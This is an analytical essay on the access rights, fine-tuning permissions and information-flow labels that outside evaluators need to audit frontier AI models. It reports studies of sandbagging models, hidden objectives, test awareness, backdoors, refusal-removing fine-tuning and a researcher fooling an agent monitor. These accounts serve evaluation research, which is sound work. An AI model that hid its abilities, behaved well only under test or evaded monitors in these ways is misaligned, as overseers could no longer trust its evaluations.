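Probes have a smaller advantage when the text does contain clues. In detecting sabotage by AI agents, the best probe scored 0.987, and the best text-based monitor scored 0.977 without seeing the agent's written reasoning. The probes used six layers spread across the model, so evaluators could not have run them with access to layer 20 alone.

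Gao proves a result that seems to contradict this. For a fixed model, the activations $A$ are a function of the input $O$, so $A = f_\theta(O)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Once the full input is known, the activations carry no further information about any outcome $Y$:

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0.$$

The two results are compatible, because computing the activations from the text requires the model itself, $f_\theta$. In the experiment with the two denials, the models had different weights, so the same text produced different activations. An evaluator without the weights can't compute these activations, but internal access makes them available.

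### Detecting awareness of a test

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot identify such a model if any cue distinguishes testing from ordinary use. Some models write that they suspect a test, and a black-box evaluator can read this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it suspected a test.

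Heidari and colleagues looked for signs that models are aware of being evaluated even when they don't say so. They built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model was told it was talking to a real user, and in the other, to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's written answers. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's ratings was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six, a random direction correlated with the ratings at least as well as the probe did.

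The models may have recognised the tests without their output mentioning it, or the probes may have responded to the style of benchmark questions. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because real users write differently from benchmark questions. The best layer also varied, and in one model the signal was strong in the earliest layers but close to chance later on. Someone therefore has to search the other layers before a developer can restrict a grant of access to one.

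**Activation steering** changes the activations while the model runs. In the toy model, the dishonest activation (2, −1) gives logits of 1 for "56", 2 for "54" and 1 for "blue", so the model prints "54". Adding (0, 2) changes the activation to (2, 1), and the model prints "56". An evaluator who has a direction for test awareness can use it to try to make the model behave as though nobody were testing it.

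In 2025, Anthropic suppressed activations related to awareness in a model that had shown almost no misbehaviour in tests, and misbehaviour increased, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts. To repeat the experiment, an outside evaluator would need the right to edit activations or a developer willing to run the edit. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have both tried the black-box alternative of making tests look more like ordinary use.

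Steering can also damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the "evaluation" side, the models more often mentioned being tested, but at some steering strengths one model returned empty answers. Steering towards honesty made models in AuditBench confess to imaginary faults, so extra misbehaviour after steering is weak evidence on its own. An evaluator would want to compare it with the effect of a random change of the same size.

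### Checking robustness

Robustness tests search for inputs that make a model fail, for example by answering a request it should refuse. With gradients, a program can search systematically by calculating how small changes to the input would affect the score of the unwanted output, making a promising change and repeating. This works directly on images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Text is made of discrete tokens, so researchers rely on approximations.

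An evaluator without gradients can estimate them by changing one input number at a time and measuring how the output changes. For an input of 10,000 numbers, this takes 10,001 requests, whereas a single gradient calculation gives all 10,000 values. The evaluator can also use an open model's gradients to search for attacks, then try those attacks on the closed model. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. Gradients are therefore useful for finding attacks, but evaluators can sometimes manage without gradients from the model under test.

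Black-box searches and human-written prompts are competitive with gradient searches for language models, and they find different failures. They tend to produce readable text, while gradient searches produce nonsensical-looking strings that a person would be unlikely to try. Casper and colleagues recommend using both. They also describe attacks that alter activations directly. If a model behaves properly even under these attacks, evaluators can be more confident in it. However, a failure found this way may never occur in use, because there may be no real input that produces the altered activations.

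Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that gradient patterns can help reveal a backdoor, a hidden phrase that switches on unwanted behaviour. Most of this evidence comes from surveys of separate studies. The surveys show that the methods work, but not how many more failures an evaluator would find in the same time with gradients than without them. Activations can also guide a search for bad behaviour. In *Value Probes* (2026), a linear probe guided the search about as well as a much more expensive judge model.

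### Raw numbers or computed results

For most of these methods, the evaluator does not need to receive the activations or gradients. The developer's server can return a probe's classification, as in the previous section, or its score. For steering, the evaluator can supply the pairs of prompts, the layer and the strength, and receive only the steered text. The server can also run a gradient search and return only the inputs it finds. The evaluator still has to choose the prompts, including ordinary ones for comparison, and may need a score for each token. Taylor and colleagues concluded that examining more closely which tokens triggered the probes could have given the blue team more confidence in the probes.

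Raw activations matter more when the evaluator does not yet know what to compute. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their sparse autoencoders several times before they could use it. Like Cywiński and colleagues, they chose models for which other researchers had already published trained autoencoders. Nobody outside the developer will have an autoencoder for an unreleased model. The developer could train one, but the evaluator would be depending on the developer's tool to find what the developer had missed. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which evaluators get complete access to a mock model, develop their methods on it, and submit the finished program to run on the real model.

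The case for handing over the weights file is weaker still. Casper and colleagues say that evaluators can attack a model, study its internal mechanisms and fine-tune it without a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell place tracing how particular components produce an answer at the deepest level of access. That work may require programs that read the weights, but the programs can run on the developer's machines. The researchers who ran the experiments on hidden objectives and sandbagging had the weights because they used open models, but they worked with activations and outputs that a server could have returned. Such a server is hard to build, and Casper and colleagues call the design of a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface an open research problem.

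The table lists the smallest set of rights that these studies support for each task. The classification is a judgement based on the studies, not a published standard. "Probe scores" means the server applies the probe and returns only the result.

| Task | Smallest sufficient rights | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure ability when the model is not sandbagging | Sample; reading logits saves requests on short answers | Strong, since the saving follows from basic statistics |
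| Detect sandbagging across many subjects | Sample, probe scores on test and ordinary prompts | Weak: the probes picked out one such model, but the blue team didn't trust them |
| Detect sandbagging on hacking tasks alone | No set of read rights has proved sufficient | Weak: probes failed on the one model tested, and prompting also accused honest models |
| Find an unknown hidden objective | Sample, with control over the whole prompt | Moderate: best in two studies, but little use on the hardest models |
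| Check whether a denial is a lie when the text gives no clue | Sample, probe scores from several layers | Moderate: excellent results in one study after an earlier failure |
| Detect unspoken awareness of a test | Probe scores, after a search for the best layer | Weak to moderate: a signal in six models that may partly reflect writing style |
| See how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test | Sample, steering run by the server | Weak to moderate: one developer's result, and steering has side effects |
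| Find inputs that cause failures | Sample; a gradient search run by the server finds further kinds | Strong for images, moderate for text |
| Explain how the model produces an answer | Read and edit activations, run approved programs over the weights | Weak: thorough explanations exist only for simple tasks |

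## Evaluations that need fine-tuning rights

The probes failed to detect Oak, the model that hid only its hacking skill in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. Fine-tuning recovered the skill, but only in tests after the game ended. Evaluators also want to train models because other people might. A thief or a paying customer could train a model to do more than it does at release, and the training could remove its safeguards.

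### Recovering hidden abilities

In the second phase of the game, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the five models. According to Taylor and colleagues, the team took one question a model had struggled with, trained the model repeatedly on a stronger model's correct solution, and kept the version that scored best on the whole test. The team hoped that a single solution would teach an honest model very little but be enough to stop a sandbagger from holding back.

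This worked on Cedar, the large model that imitated a smaller one. The team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. But the team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no change in its hacking score, and withdrew its accusation against Oak, which had been its only correct one. It ended up judging two of the five models correctly. After the game, training on one solved hacking challenge raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. An evaluator who is allowed to train a model only on tasks the developer picks could therefore miss a model like Oak.

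Fine-tuning also exposes abilities that a developer believes it has removed. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied 65 versions of a small Llama model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to erase dangerous biology knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a separate prompt-based attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. The most successful unlearning method had cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 70 to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. The best prompt-based attack raised it to 28 per cent, and the best attack on activations or weights raised it to 66. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps. All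 65 versions came from the same original model, so the margin may differ for other models, but a developer can't show by prompting alone that an ability is gone.

An evaluator may sometimes get the same result without changing the weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, worked with eleven models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. By editing activations, they recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to an activation $a$. Their method instead sets its component along a direction $v$ to the value $t^\star$ that it has when the model answers honestly:

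$$a \mapsto a - (a \cdot v)\,v + t^\star v$$

In the toy model, with $v = (0, 1)$ and $t^\star = 1$, the dishonest activation (2, −1) becomes (2, 1), and the model prints "56".

To find $v$ and $t^\star$, Le and colleagues compared the model's activations with and without the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who had the password would not need the method. Instead of using the password, that paper supplies the opening words of the answer and treats the model's response as roughly honest. Le and colleagues' method also failed on models with additional training that disrupted their activations whenever the password was missing. The researchers tested it on multiple-choice questions and short programs, so it remains unproven on hacking challenges that take many steps.

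Some models resist training too. Reinforcement learning strengthens those of a model's own attempts that score well, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never makes a good attempt. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning failed on the most resistant test models, while training on good examples restored the hidden skills. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to withhold software flaws, which it kept doing through a modest amount of training on unrelated conversations. The same training cut the original honest model's success rate from 71 to 32 per cent. A low score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model never had the ability, that it is still hiding it, or that the training did damage.

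### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A higher score after training is also ambiguous. In the auditing game, one demonstration raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to accuse it. Most models, including honest ones, became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Even Oak's gain was misleadingly large, because training raised its hacking score by 35 points while the password raised it by only 13. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

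Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removal may be enough for a release decision, because an ability that one example can bring out matters whether or not the model was hiding it. But to accuse a model of sandbagging, an evaluator has to establish that it was hiding the ability.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell whether fine-tuning recovers facts or teaches them. They took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, such as the years of historical events, trained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another, so whatever the model got right beyond chance must already have been in its weights. The model recovered at least 88 per cent of its original accuracy.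 This design is hard to apply to hacking, because solving one challenge teaches something about the next.

The speed of learning gives a further clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how much worse the model does on each new example than it will do at the end of training:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

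Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average loss on fresh examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models start with a loss of 3 and reach 0.5 after training on 100 examples. One drops to 0.5 after the first example, so its sum is 2.5. The other improves steadily, and its loss exceeds 0.5 by an average of 1.25, so its sum is 125. Both end with the same loss, but the first model's smaller sum suggests that it already had the ability.

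This is only a clue, because in the tic-tac-toe case a single example was enough to teach the winning moves. To use the measure, an evaluator needs the loss on each example before each training step. The developer's server could report that loss without showing any weights, although the loss reveals the probability of the correct answer, as it did with the toy model earlier.

### Estimating what others could make of a model

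An evaluator who studies misuse may want to teach a model new abilities, because an attacker could do the same. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company published the weights of gpt-oss (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. One stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. They also trained the model for biology with a web browser and, separately, for hacking on 264 competition challenges.

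On one test about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the tuned model scored above human experts. Most of the gains in biology came from ending refusals and adding a browser. The tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Hacking training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and without hints the model failed every exercise that required breaking into a simulated network. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

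Wallace and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the worst case because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also had OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which an outside evaluator would not have. OpenAI did the training itself, then ran further biology tests on the resulting model with SecureBio, a non-profit. An evaluator can assess a worst case this way without the right to train the model, but it has to trust that the developer tried hard.

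Charnock and colleagues note in their January 2026 taxonomy that such estimates matter most for models users can modify, either because the weights are public or because the company sells fine-tuning as a service. For other models, the main threat of this kind is theft.

Testing whether safety training lasts takes less effort than estimating the worst case. The evaluator fine-tunes the model briefly and checks whether it still refuses what it refused before. Che and colleagues attacked eight models trained to refuse harmful requests and found that changing activations or weights could break all the safety-training methods tested. *TamperBench* (2026) collects such attacks in a test suite that covers both harmless and hostile training data. It measures general ability alongside harmful answers, which matters because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer write a coherent plan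 is little use to an attacker.

### Dividing the right to fine-tune

These tasks need different parts of the "fine-tune" right in the list of eight rights, so the table divides it into six parts. This division was made for the table and is not a published standard. The entries are judgements based on the studies above.

| Right | Recover a hidden ability | Estimate the worst case | Test whether safety training lasts |
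|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the data | Yes, including examples of the tested task | Yes, in large amounts | Yes, both harmless and harmful |
| Choose the loss | Not shown to be necessary | Not shown to be necessary | Only for specialised attacks |
| Use reinforcement learning | When nobody can supply good examples | Yes, or the developer runs it | Not usually |
| Sample the result | Yes | Yes, with tools such as a browser | Yes |
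| Read the changed weights | No | No | No |
| Keep the checkpoint | Until the tests are finished | Until the tests are finished | Until the tests are finished |

Choosing the training data can also reveal information about the evaluator's secret questions. If the training runs on the developer's machines, the developer may see the examples, and examples of the tested task resemble those questions. The one-example method limits this exposure. Reinforcement learning needs a program that scores the model's attempts, and for hacking challenges that program may contain the answers.

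A custom loss function is risky for the developer because it is a program that runs next to the model's internals. If it can use activations and the server reports its value, the evaluator can write a "loss" that equals one activation and read it from the training log. Taylor and colleagues restored the performance of their sandbagging models with ordinary training on examples, so a developer can refuse custom losses for that test without weakening it much. For methods that need a custom loss, the developer could offer a menu of losses it has checked.

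An evaluator who sees how fine-tuning changed the weights can also work out activations that the developer withheld. Suppose the server trains the toy model for one step on the answer "56" and shows the evaluator only the weight changes. With a step size of 0.1, the two weights for "56" increase by about 0.056 and 0.028. These increases equal the step size times $(1 - p)$ times the activation, where $p$ is the 72 per cent probability of "56". Dividing the increases by $0.1 \times 0.28$ gives the withheld activation, (2, 1). An evaluator who can sample the new version rarely needs this information.

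For a test of hidden hacking skill, the smallest set of fine-tuning rights that the evidence supports would let the evaluator choose a few solved hacking challenges, train the model on them with the ordinary loss, and sample from the trained model while it has access to hacking tools. The rights should also cover a comparison model that isn't sandbagging, so that the evaluator can see how much the same training improves it. The evidence for even these rights comes from a test of one model, run after the game by people who knew which model was sandbagging.

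### When a helpful-only model is enough

A developer can often spare the evaluator some training by supplying a helpful-only model, which the evaluator only needs to sample from. This works when refusals are the only obstacle, as they largely were on the biological-threat test where gpt-oss scored zero. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, to approximate what an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. For the hacking tests, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7 per cent of the time.

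Training a model to stop refusing does not stop it from sandbagging. When the blue team tried this, refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbagging models did no better and scores on most tests declined. Earlier studies had restored some hidden abilities this way. Taylor and colleagues suggest they succeeded because their training material was often much closer to the test questions.

A helpful-only model is also a different checkpoint from the one the developer will release. If the developer made it from an earlier version, it may lack a tendency to sandbag that the release version picked up later. It may also be less capable if the training that removed refusals damaged it. Wallace and colleagues found they could avoid such damage with some adjustment. An evaluator should ask for both versions and compare them on harmless tests to check for damage. Testing even a well-made helpful-only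 model won't establish whether the release version's safeguards survive fine-tuning, or what capabilities an attacker could add by training it on hacking.

An evaluator can also fine-tune the helpful-only model. In the sandbagging test, the evaluator would then be kept from mistaking refusals for hidden skill. Fine-tuning it would also produce a model that has no safeguards and might be more skilled than any version the developer had made.

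### The checkpoint that fine-tuning creates

Each training run adds a column to the access matrix, because the new checkpoint is a new object. Under the rule of fail-safe defaults, that column starts empty. Copying the old checkpoint's permissions into it would be a mistake, because someone cleared to query a model that refuses harmful requests may have no reason to query one that doesn't.

The developer can't tell from the training data whether the new checkpoint is safe. Finke and colleagues found that unrelated conversations were enough to undo sandbagging in several of their comparison models, and harmless data can similarly weaken safeguards. It is safer to treat every checkpoint an evaluator makes as having no safeguards until tests show otherwise. Only the people who run those tests should be able to sample it, and nobody should be able to copy it. The developer should delete it when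 the grant ends and never use it in a product. OpenAI did not release its tuned versions of gpt-oss, even though it published the original weights.

The training files need protection too. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator's custom datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards could help an attacker if they leaked. The evaluator also has reason to keep the checkpoint out of the training of later models, because the checkpoint may have memorised test material.

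An evaluator may want to keep the fine-tuned checkpoint in case the developer disputes a finding. It could instead keep the training data and a record of the settings, while the developer keeps the original checkpoint. They could then repeat the run and get a very similar model without having stored a dangerous one.

The grant also has to specify whether the evaluator may fine-tune the new checkpoint again. Suppose the developer allows 16 training steps per run. If the evaluator may also fine-tune each checkpoint it creates, it can train for 160 steps over ten successive runs, so the per-run limit doesn't cap total training. A training limit should therefore apply to all steps taken since the developer's original checkpoint.

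## Need-to-know rules for what each person may see

The rights described so far control what an evaluator may do to a model, but not where information goes after someone has read it. Suppose the analyst who may read activations at layer 20 pastes some of them into a notes file that the whole team can open. Every request to the server was properly authorized, but teammates without that right can now see the activations. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described the same gap in the computers of the time, which mostly checked direct access to a file and not where its contents went afterwards. The remedy is to label the information itself and give every file made from it a label at least as strict.

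### Labels

A label consists of a secrecy level and a set of subject areas, called categories. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a government scheme in which the levels are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, and a category can stand for a project. Both files and people have labels. A person's level is their clearance, and their categories are the subjects they need to know about.

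One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

$$(l_1, C_1) \ge (l_2, C_2) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad l_1 \ge l_2 \ \text{ and } \ C_2 \subseteq C_1$$

The scheme represents need-to-know with categories, so a top-secret clearance for category A dominates a secret file in A but not one in B.

Suppose two analysts work on the sandbagging test. One reads activations, and the other searches the training data for examples that could have taught the model to hold back. Neither needs the other's material. With three levels (public, confidential and secret), the labels might look like this invented example:

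| File or person | Level | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 20 | secret | activations |
| Training records | confidential | training data |
| Activation analyst | secret | activations |
| Data analyst | secret | training data |
| Evaluator's lead | secret | activations, training data |

A real scheme needs fewer labels than there are possible combinations of levels and categories. Four levels and eight categories allow $4 \times 2^8 = 1{,}024$ combinations, but Sandhu cites a military example of that size that used only 21.

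### The Bell–LaPadula rules

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation defined two rules for programs based on labels. A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. People often shorten the rules to "no read up, no write down". Together they ensure that whatever a program reads can end up only in files at least as restricted as the original.

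The read rule keeps the data analyst away from the activations. The write rule would have stopped the activation analyst's software from saving the activations in the team's notes file. The write rule restricts software because, as *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy* (Sandhu, 1992) explains, no computer can stop a malicious person from passing on secrets by other means. It guards against a program that copies data without its user's knowledge, as a downloaded plotting tool might. To send an ordinary email, the analyst can log in with a lower label, in a session that can't open the activations.

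Denning pointed out that a program can also leak information by doing nothing. If a program writes a warning to a public log whenever a probe's score is high, readers who see no warning learn that every score was low. The write rule prevents this too, because a program that can read activations may not write to the public log. People can leak information the same way in conversation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against confirming that METR does not have access to something. If staff usually denied having access, a refusal to answer would reveal the cases where METR did have it.

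### The joint report

Say the activation analyst finds an unusual pattern at layer 20 on hacking prompts, and the data analyst finds several hundred training examples with deliberately wrong answers. The two findings together might tell a reader how to build a model that hides an ability, even if neither would do so alone. Denning's rule for combined information is to use the least restrictive label that dominates both sources, called their join:

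$$(l_1, C_1) \oplus (l_2, C_2) = (\max(l_1, l_2),\ C_1 \cup C_2)$$

Under this rule, the joint report gets the level "secret", from the activations, and both categories. Neither analyst's label dominates that label, so neither may read the report they wrote together. Each could still add a section to it, since the rules allow writing upwards.

Access also depends on whether a file's label can change. If the data analyst tries to paste a paragraph into the activation analyst's notes, a system with fixed labels blocks the paste. Denning also considered labels that change with a file's contents. With these, the paste succeeds, but the label on the notes rises to the join and the activation analyst can no longer open the notes.

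The simplest solution is the one in the table, where the evaluator's lead holds both categories and assembles the report. Denning showed that under a few plausible assumptions any two labels have exactly one join, and that the order in which labels are combined doesn't matter. A computer can therefore label a report drawn from dozens of sources without asking anyone. But a join never lowers a label. Even if the lead cut the report to one harmless sentence, it would keep its label until someone with authority deliberately released it under rules like those in the next section.

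### Roles and tiers

Many organisations assign access by job. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tiers of access for a developer's internal auditors, and the same design could apply to outside evaluators. Generalist auditors get read-only access to policies, governance documents, and personnel and finance records through the ordinary corporate systems. Technical evaluators get access to the weights, logs of attempted attacks on the model, tests for dangerous abilities and records of security incidents. They work in a "clean room", with no outside network and no way to export data. The paper's precedent is the US Federal Reserve's rules for confidential information from bank supervision, which restrict access by role, purpose and sensitivity.

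Roles are easy to administer, but these two are broad. Both analysts in the sandbagging test would be technical evaluators, so both could read everything in that tier. Dividing the role in two would fix this, but it wouldn't control who may read what the analysts write. If a technical evaluator's summary leaves the clean room and someone files it with the governance documents, every generalist can read it, because the system checks only who is requesting a file and where it is stored. With labels, the summary would keep the categories of its sources, and the system would block generalists from reading it.

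Labels are also incomplete, because they cover reading and writing but not operations such as fine-tuning. An evaluator can use roles to control operations and labels to control information. METR's practice is close to this. It marks chat channels and documents with one of six confidentiality levels and adds a separate silo for each sensitive project, which works much like a category. Only the researchers involved in a model's evaluation can see what the model writes. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes role-based access combined with a rule that every new project starts at the highest secrecy level and anyone who wants to lower it must justify the change.

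### Secrets on both sides

Someone has to assign the labels and clearances in a Bell–LaPadula system, and on the developer's server that is the developer. It could create a category for the evaluator's secret test questions and give none of its engineers clearance for it, but it could also grant them clearance the next day, so the evaluator needs a rule that the developer can't change.

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) presents labels designed for parties who don't trust each other. Each label lists the information's owners and the readers each owner accepts. Someone may read the information only if every owner accepts them. When a program combines two sources, the result keeps the owners of both. If someone owns both sources, their list in the new label keeps only the readers they accepted for both.

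Let $D$ be the developer and $E$ the evaluator. The developer labels the model's activations $\{D: D, E\}$, meaning that it owns them and that both parties may read them. The evaluator labels its questions $\{E: E\}$. Running the model on the questions produces activations that depend on both, with the label

$$\{D: D, E;\ \ E: E\}.$$

Only $E$ is on both lists, so the developer may not read these activations, even though they come from its own model. If the developer needs to reproduce a failure, the evaluator can add $D$ to its own list. The evaluator can't change the developer's list, so it can't publish the activations without the developer's agreement. Myers and Liskov's example is a medical study in which researchers run patient records through another company's statistics package. The researchers don't want the company to leak the records, and the company wants to keep its database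 from the researchers.

The lists can also name individuals, but that restricts access to the joint report even further. Suppose the developer lets only itself and the activation analyst read the activations, and only itself and the data analyst read the training data. The report draws on both sources, so the developer's list for it contains only the developer. The evaluator's list contains the two analysts and the lead. Nobody is on both lists, so nobody may read the report. If the developer had accepted the lead as a reader of both sources, the lead could read it.

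In this scheme, a program can process information that its user may not read, because it can write the results only where the label permits. The developer's server could therefore run the secret questions without any engineer seeing them. Myers and Liskov assume, however, that both parties can trust the machine to enforce the labels. Because the developer controls the server, the questions would have to stay inside an enclave, a protected computing environment (described in a later section).

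### Evaluators who work for rival developers

An evaluator may hold valid clearances from two competing developers. Neither developer's labels would stop the evaluator from learning a training method at one company and mentioning it at the other. In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised a rule for the same problem in finance, where an analyst may not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. They grouped files by company, and competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. If $H(p)$ is the set of companies whose files person $p$ has already opened, $p$ may open the files of company $c$ exactly when

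$$c \in H(p) \quad \text{or no company in } H(p) \text{ competes with } c.$$

A new researcher can start with any developer. After opening Anthropic's files, they may not open OpenAI's, but they may still work for a hospital.

Brewer and Nash argued that Bell–LaPadula labels could not express this rule, because a fixed clearance doesn't record what someone has already read. If an analyst falls ill, a manager can't tell from a colleague's clearance whether that colleague may take over. Sandhu answered that labels can express the rule if each person's label starts empty and rises as they read. The join of two rivals' labels is a top label that nobody may hold, so the system refuses any request that would raise a person's label to it. Someone who already has inside knowledge starts instead with a label that reflects it, which matters for evaluators who hire people from developers.

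METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a useful test of the rule. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it monitored AI use. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

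Brewer and Nash proved that a conflict class needs at least as many people as it has companies, so this project would need at least four researchers. With two analysts and a lead for each company, as in the sandbagging test, it would need 12 people. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. METR's silos alone don't make a Chinese Wall, because a rule that only people on a project may see its material would still let one researcher join all four projects.

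Information can also leak through files that both sides use. For example, one researcher might adapt METR's shared test code to something secret about Anthropic's model, and a colleague evaluating OpenAI's model could then read the code. To prevent such leaks, Brewer and Nash banned people from writing to one company's files if they can read another's confidential files. Sandhu objected that a consultant with two clients could then write nothing at all, and applied the write rule to each login session rather than to each person. Under Sandhu's rule, a researcher could use the shared code in a session for the Anthropic evaluation, but would have to save any changes with Anthropic's material. Improving the shared version would require a session without access to that material. METR similarly makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation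 can open.

### Separating people or organisations

If the rule applied to people, METR could have used a separate team for each company, and the people writing the public report would have seen only what the companies had approved. Brewer and Nash let everyone read "sanitized" information, which no longer reveals the company it came from. Information from four companies is hard to sanitize, because each company knows its own practices and has only three others to guess between.

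If the rule had applied to whole organisations, METR could have worked with only one of the four companies. Each company would have needed its own evaluator, and no evaluator could have compared confidential evidence across companies. An evaluator with only one developer to study would also have more to lose by criticising it.

Separate organisations protect better against some leaks than teams in the same office, which share managers, computers and conversations. METR tries to limit such leaks with mock questioning during staff training and a log of slips and near misses. It also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

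Separating people also wastes some expertise. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. That researcher would be well qualified to examine other companies' monitoring, but the rule would forbid it. Even so, separating people seems the better choice while few organisations can do this work, because separating organisations would have ruled out METR's project.

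Neither version of the rule removes an evaluator's incentive to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships affected the project. It let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved disclosures. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant free model access from them. Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for, but it refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It also takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

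## Rules for what evaluators may publish

The evaluator's lead can read the joint report on the sandbagging test, but the public may not read any of it, including the verdict, until someone lowers its label. A publication rule must specify who may lower the label and how much of the secret material may be released with the verdict. It should also prevent that person from releasing only the parts that suit them.

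### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a very strict standard for keeping secrets. Take the full history of commands that people gave a system, and delete the commands of everyone who worked with secrets. If the public would still have seen exactly the same outputs, the secret work has not interfered with the public's view. They called this property **noninterference**. For a single program or report, the usual version compares two possible secrets. Let $R(p,s)$ be the report that results from public information $p$ and secret $s$. Noninterference then requires

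$$R(p,s) = R(p,s') \quad \text{for all } p, s, s'.$$

The Bell–LaPadula rules restrict particular reads and writes. Noninterference restricts what outsiders can learn, so it also forbids leaks that involve no forbidden file. For example, if an evaluator always published reassuring results within a week and worrying ones after a month, the timing alone would violate noninterference.

No useful safety evaluation can satisfy noninterference. Let $h$ be a model with no hacking skill and $b$ a model that hides its hacking skill, and suppose the two look alike to the public. Noninterference requires $R(p,h) = R(p,b)$, so the evaluator must publish the same report about both. Readers learn something new from a report only if it could differ between models that look alike to the public, and noninterference rules that out.

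Noninterference prevents a test's results from informing readers even if the test makes errors. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of sandbagging models and 10 per cent of honest ones. A reader who put the chance of sandbagging at 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) should multiply those odds by 80/10 when a model is flagged, which gives 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. Noninterference would require the test to flag both kinds of model at the same rate, so the reader's estimate would stay at 20 per cent whatever the evaluator published.

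Publishing any finding therefore takes **declassification**, a deliberate and rule-governed release of information derived from secrets.

### What, who, where and when

*Dimensions and Principles of Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2005) sorts the published approaches to declassification by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

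One can write the answer to "what" as an exception to noninterference. The parties choose a function $e$ of the secret, and the report may depend on the secret only through $e$:

$$e(s) = e(s') \;\Rightarrow\; R(p,s) = R(p,s').$$

If $e$ returns only the verdict, "sandbagging" or "not sandbagging", then two models with the same verdict must get the same report, so the evaluator can't mention which layer gave the signal. If $e$ returns the whole secret, the evaluator may publish everything.

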